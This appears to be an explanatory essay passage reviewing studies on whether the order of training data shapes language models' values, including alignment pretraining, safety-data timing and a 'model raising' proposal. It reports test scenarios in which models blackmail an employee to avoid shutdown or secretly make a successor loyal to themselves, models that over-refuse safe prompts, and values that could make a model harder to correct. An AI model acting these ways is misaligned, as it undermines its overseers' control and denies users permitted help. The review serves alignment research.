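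Other evidence supports high path dependence. Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that trained on the same data but generalised very differently. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post describes a small network that was trained with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps. The penalty changed the boundary the network drew between two classes, and the new boundary remained for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. Another commenter points out that it's much easier to find one difference between two networks than to show that they agree on every possible input, so claims of low path dependence need more evidence. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in the talk but considered both views plausible.

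Later training can also overwrite earlier learning, as when the language models trained by Constantinescu and colleagues forgot their first language. This counts against early lessons having a lasting influence, but order would still matter. If later lessons always overwrote earlier ones, swapping two lessons would change which one the model kept. An engineer who wanted a model to keep a goal would then need to teach that goal last or keep teaching it throughout training.

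A change to the coin experiment could help to separate the effect of learning order from the effect of a goal's simplicity. An agent could first train with coins in random places until it reliably sought them out, then continue with every coin at the right-hand end, so that seeking the coin and running right would both earn the full reward. If early learning persists, the agent should still go for the coin when tested with one on the left. If training favours the simpler goal regardless of history, the agent should gradually start running past coins on the left.

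## Do experiments show that order changes a language model's values?

In Brown and Young's mazes, every agent trained on each of its goals for the same number of steps, so comparing two orders was fairly simple. Experiments on language models are harder to interpret because researchers usually add text about safety or good behaviour to the training data and then test the finished model. If it behaves better, the extra text may have helped, but the result doesn't show whether its place in training mattered. Claims about order and values often mix up three questions that need separate comparisons.

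| Question | What should differ between the models | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does data about values matter? | Whether a model receives the data | All other training |
| Does its timing matter? | When a model receives the data | The data itself, including the amount |
| Does the effect survive? | Whether, or when, a model received the data | The later training that every model goes through before the test |

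As with images, the amount is hard to keep fixed, because a later start usually means less of the added text.

An early study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023), used models of around 100 million parameters. According to a summary in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), using human preferences during pretraining produced less toxic text than adding them by fine-tuning. This result is often cited as a reason to start early. But a model that learns from preferences throughout pretraining usually gets far more of that training than one that learns from them only at the end, so the result could be due to the amount of preference training rather than its timing.

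Most of these experiments count how often a model refuses harmful requests, or record which of two actions it picks in a written dilemma. These behaviors may not reflect the model's values. A model can refuse because it has learned what a refusal looks like, without any broader preference that would guide it in an unfamiliar situation.

### Reading about well-behaved AI

The best evidence that data about values matters comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested whether a model that reads about misbehaving AI comes to expect an AI, including itself, to misbehave. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents.

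Some of the models were also trained on synthetic documents that other language models wrote in the style of research papers, news articles and science fiction. Each document described an AI facing a high-stakes choice. In one set the AI chose well and explained why it had rejected the alternative, and in the other it chose badly. When included, each set made up about 1 percent of a model's training data.

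To test the models, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with the help of a language model. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help an AI pursue its own aims against its developers' interests. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the bad action.

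| Training data | Questions matched by the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters because the researchers wrote the synthetic documents to cover the same scenarios as the first group of questions. Good examples also helped on questions that no document was written for, but bad examples had no similar effect on them.

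So data about values clearly mattered on this test, but it is less clear how far the change extended. Documents about well-behaved AI hardly affected the models' scores on a standard personality questionnaire, and Tice and colleagues suggest that the documents' effect on general personality may be fairly narrow. The models were also too small to be tested on acting independently over many steps, so a good score shows only which action a model picks in answer to a written question.

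### Early, late or throughout

Tice and colleagues also varied when they trained the models on the synthetic documents. Some models got them throughout, others only during midtraining, and others only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end, before post-training, half of which were synthetic. All the models then had the same post-training. This was fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

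These are the scores on the matched questions before and after post-training.

| When the model read the documents | Synthetic tokens | Good AI: before | Good AI: after | Bad AI: before | Bad AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
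| Very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, the later documents had the larger effect in both directions, although there were far fewer of them. This fits the fact that recent training data usually has more influence.

After post-training, the model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout training still had the best score. But the model that had read about it only in a final stretch, about 0.2 percent of its training, was just 2 points behind. This counts against the idea that values must be present from the beginning to have much influence. If there were an early window for learning them, the late model should have done much worse.

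The same table offers some support for the opposite view. The model trained on good examples throughout had a 35.5-point advantage over the baseline before post-training and a 21.7-point advantage afterward, so it kept 61 percent. The midtraining model kept 28 percent, and the model trained on them at the very end kept 45 percent. Values learned early might therefore be harder to remove. However, the first model also trained on 11 times as many synthetic tokens, and this repetition could explain the result equally well. An early start also can't explain why the midtraining model kept less than the model trained on the documents last.

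The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. The table's post-training scores come from questions with no introduction. When the prompt told the models they were AI assistants, the model that had read good examples throughout scored 12.4 percent and the baseline scored 41.0 percent, so more of the original advantage remained.

The midtraining and very-end models are the only ones in the table with equal amounts of synthetic text. After post-training, the very-end model did 9 points better. This comparison comes closer to isolating timing, but the synthetic documents made up 1 percent of the midtraining data and 50 percent of the final billion tokens, and the learning rate went back up for that final stretch. Concentrated synthetic documents may be more effective than diluted ones wherever they come in training.

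More surprisingly, a model that read about badly behaved AI throughout ended up with a lower misalignment score than one that had read no synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, early and late exposure could have opposite effects on the finished model, and order would matter a great deal. But here too the early model had read 11 times as much. Its score had also fallen sharply near the start of midtraining, while it was still reading bad examples at the same rate, which Tice and colleagues cannot explain.

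Each model comes from a single training run, which cost about $35,000. The published error bars measure how much the scores vary with the wording of the questions, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. A gap of 2 points could easily disappear or reverse if the models were trained again.

### Starting safety data partway through

Sam and colleagues studied timing directly by training four models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. They started with text from which harmful material had been removed. For three of the models, they added material based on the harmful text after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training. The fourth model never received it.

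The added material included harmful passages that another language model had rewritten to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers. It also included conversations, based on the worst passages, in which an assistant declines a request. In some runs, harmful text contained a special marker at random points, so that the model being trained would learn to predict the marker when a passage was becoming harmful.

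In ordinary top-k decoding, the model picks each new token at random from the most likely candidates, in this experiment the top ten. The marker makes an alternative possible, called SafeBeam, in which the model develops ten continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the marker.

The researchers tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some safety examples, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The last test matters because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless.

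The best starting time depended on the decoding method. With top-k decoding, the models that received the material from 20 or 60 percent onwards were the safest after pretraining and instruction tuning, and a 20 percent start was best after the mathematics fine-tuning. With SafeBeam, starting at 0 percent was best at all three stages. But on a separate robustness test with prompts designed to defeat each model's safety training, the SafeBeam models with a 20 or 60 percent start scored better. Timing made no noticeable difference with top-k decoding in that test.

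Sam and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this. A model that already has a good command of language might absorb lessons about safety more deeply, whereas one that receives them at the start might learn shallow rules. SafeBeam depends on the model predicting the marker accurately, and longer practice should improve that. The second explanation fits another result, in which a simple classifier trained on the models' internal features separated safe and harmful text best in the models that had seen the marker from the beginning.

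But the SafeBeam result may show only that early practice makes a model better at detecting harmful text, an ability the decoding program then uses to choose a safe answer. That would not be evidence that early training gives a model better values, because a model can recognise harmful text without being disposed to avoid it.

The amount of safety material also varied. The model that started at 0 percent trained on the full mixture for 600 billion tokens, while the others did so for 480 billion and 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the amount can't be the whole explanation, because more material did not consistently make a model safer. However, an amount somewhere in the middle could still be best. If too much rewritten material does harm, the model that started at 20 percent could be safer than the one that started at 0 percent because it trained on less of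 it.

It would help to train one more model on the full mixture for the first 80 percent of the tokens and on the filtered text alone for the last 20 percent. It would train on as much safety material as the model that started on that material at 20 percent, but earlier. If the two behaved differently after the same fine-tuning, timing would be the likely reason.

The results also don't clearly identify a single best starting time. For top-k decoding after the mathematics fine-tuning, Sam and colleagues report favourable starts of 0 or 20 percent in one place and 20 to 60 percent in another. They average their safety scores over five sets of answers, which shows how much a model's answers vary but probably not how much the scores would change if they repeated the pretraining.

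### What later training leaves in place

Developers rarely stop training a model once it behaves well, so early safety training is of little use if the next stage undoes it. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that models given safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning remained stable as the fine-tuning data contained less and less about safety, while models without that middle stage became less safe. This is good evidence that the effects of earlier training can survive, but the first group received additional safety training as well as receiving it earlier. A fair test of timing would move the same safety data from one stage to the other.

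Behaviour can also get worse and then better again within post-training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows twelve released checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On one safety test, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. In the branch trained to follow instructions, the rate fell to 3.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, rose with DPO, and then fell to 3.9 percent after reinforcement learning. In the branch trained to reason at length, the rate was 8.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning, also rose with DPO, and ended at 7.6 percent.

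An engineer who checked only the finished model would miss these changes. But the stages used different data and objectives, so the checkpoints can't show what would have happened if the stages had come in another order.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe experiments at Anthropic on larger models. Their main tests put a model in charge of tasks in a fictional organisation and give it a chance to achieve its goal unethically. In one scenario, it could blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down.

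Researchers took pretrained models and trained them on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, before giving them ordinary chat training. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. With a large set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

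To test whether such gains last, the researchers continued training four versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning. One had received only general fine-tuning, and the other three had been trained on the constitutional documents first. Those three kept their advantage. However, the reinforcement learning pushed the models toward harmlessness, as the documents had, so this was an easier test than training that rewarded something else.

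The experiments show that such documents help and that the benefit can last. They don't compare an earlier position with a later one, because the documents always came between pretraining and chat training.

Experiments show that changing the training examples can greatly change a model's behaviour even when the stage of training stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned one model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical in situations much like the tests. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1 percent. Conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.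 A weak result from late training may therefore be due to the examples used rather than their timing.

The content of stories may matter in the same way. Tice and colleagues found that midtraining on fiction about kind and reliable AIs worked much less well than their targeted documents did. They suspect that too much of each story was about plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. The Anthropic stories were written to follow the constitution and often described the AI's reasons, and the models were more capable. Either difference could explain why those stories helped.

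One observation by Kutasov and colleagues does suggest that earlier lessons persist after later training. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that safety training had shaped the Claude character, and that outside that character the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, partly from science fiction. They attribute this to gaps in the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had almost no examples of an AI using tools. Their later results suggest that broader training at the same late stage largely closed those gaps.

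Success on one set of tests can still mislead. Lindsey (2026), who leads the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of its models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, in which some lessons generalised much better than others. Values taught early could be just as narrow as values taught late, so supporters of early training would need to compare the two before taking Lindsey's remark as a sign that values taught late are superficial.

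### The same text in a different place

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It describes models trained on safety text in a small final window of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, they refused no more often than models whose final window had contained other text. But when both kinds of model then went through the same DPO, those trained on safety text last kept much more of their tendency to refuse. The same happened with reinforcement learning.

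The effect appeared only when the safety text came last, which suggests that position mattered as well as content. It also appeared in a second model, and the reported averages come from three training seeds. This is path dependence, because two models that behaved alike responded differently to the same further training.

It gives less support to the idea that early training shapes values, because the effect depended on the end of pretraining rather than the beginning. The effect also shrank as the final window became a smaller share of pretraining, so a window of the same length might make no difference in a full-sized model trained on trillions of tokens.

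It is also doubtful that the models had learned a value. The ones that kept refusing harmful prompts also refused more safe or borderline prompts. They had kept a general tendency to refuse, whereas a model that cared about preventing harm should be better at telling harmful prompts from the rest.

This evidence would be stronger if the models had read exactly the same documents in two different orders. For example, one model could read a block of safety text at the beginning of pretraining and another at the end, with all other documents in the same order. Both would then go through identical post-training. The experimenter would need to repeat this with several random seeds and test the models on choices the safety text had not covered. Even then, the models could differ because one had read the safety text more recently. A third model that read the block in the middle would help to distinguish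 a special early period from ordinary forgetting.

Order can also vary within a single stage. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, each trained from three seeds. On prompts unlike those in training, the staged version's rate of harmful responses was 13.6 percentage points lower. The models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

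This is a sizeable improvement, and three seeds make it less likely to be luck. But it may not come from order. As with the word-frequency curriculum that Bengio and colleagues used, the staging may have given the models more practice with some of the examples, which a random-order control would help to check. The staging also took place entirely in post-training, so even a benefit from order would not show whether values should come before capabilities.

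*The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports that a model learned information contained only in the order of its examples. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that different orders helped or harmed particular grammatical skills in small models. Neither result is about a model's preferences, but both give reason to doubt that models trained on the same data will always learn the same things.

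### Values from the first token

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose a much more thorough change. Developers now build a capable model first and try to give it good values afterward, which the researchers think leaves the values easy to remove. They would instead commit to a set of values "from training token 1 onward", so that a model learns its skills and values together and the two are hard to separate.

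They plan to rewrite the whole training corpus. For a novel, the model would read a narrator's account of reading it instead of the bare text. It would learn facts through experiences and conversations, such as one with a grandfather who explains forestry and also teaches care for the forest. The material would progress from simple to complex, beginning with definitions of honesty, then historical cases of corruption, then dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

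Aydin and colleagues offer this as a proposal and report no experiments. They describe their ideas as food for thought and cite Korbak and colleagues as an encouraging first step. They base part of their case on a comparison with raising a child, though they warn against relying on it too heavily.

The evidence so far partly supports the proposal. Tice and colleagues showed that pretraining data can influence how a model behaves after post-training, so it's reasonable to think about values before the last stage. But their model that saw good examples only at the very end did almost as well as the one that saw them throughout, and Sam and colleagues got better results by waiting when they used top-k decoding. These findings don't refute the proposal, because neither group rewrote the entire corpus around a single narrator, but they make it hard to argue that the first token is a uniquely good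 place to start.

Nobody could rewrite a whole corpus by hand, so Aydin and colleagues suggest that an existing model do it. That teacher would have acquired its own values late, through the kind of post-training they criticise. They argue that the teacher can do this safely because nobody would be trying to manipulate it, and that the student would hold the same values more firmly. The second claim needs testing, because if values taught late are good enough to guide the rewriting, the case for starting early depends on whether the student's values are harder to remove.

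A model whose values are closely tied to everything it knows could also be harder to correct if its developers chose those values badly. Aydin and colleagues discuss the difficulty of choosing values and accept that such a model might not adapt easily to different purposes, but they see resistance to change mainly as an advantage.

The full plan changes the narrator, the content and the amount of moral instruction along with the order, so a positive result would not show that order was responsible. A more informative trial would rewrite a small corpus once and train three models on it: one in the proposed order, one with the same text shuffled, and one with the moral material held back until the end. All three would then receive the same fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Comparing their choices in new dilemmas would show whether learning the moral material early had made the first model's values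 last longer.
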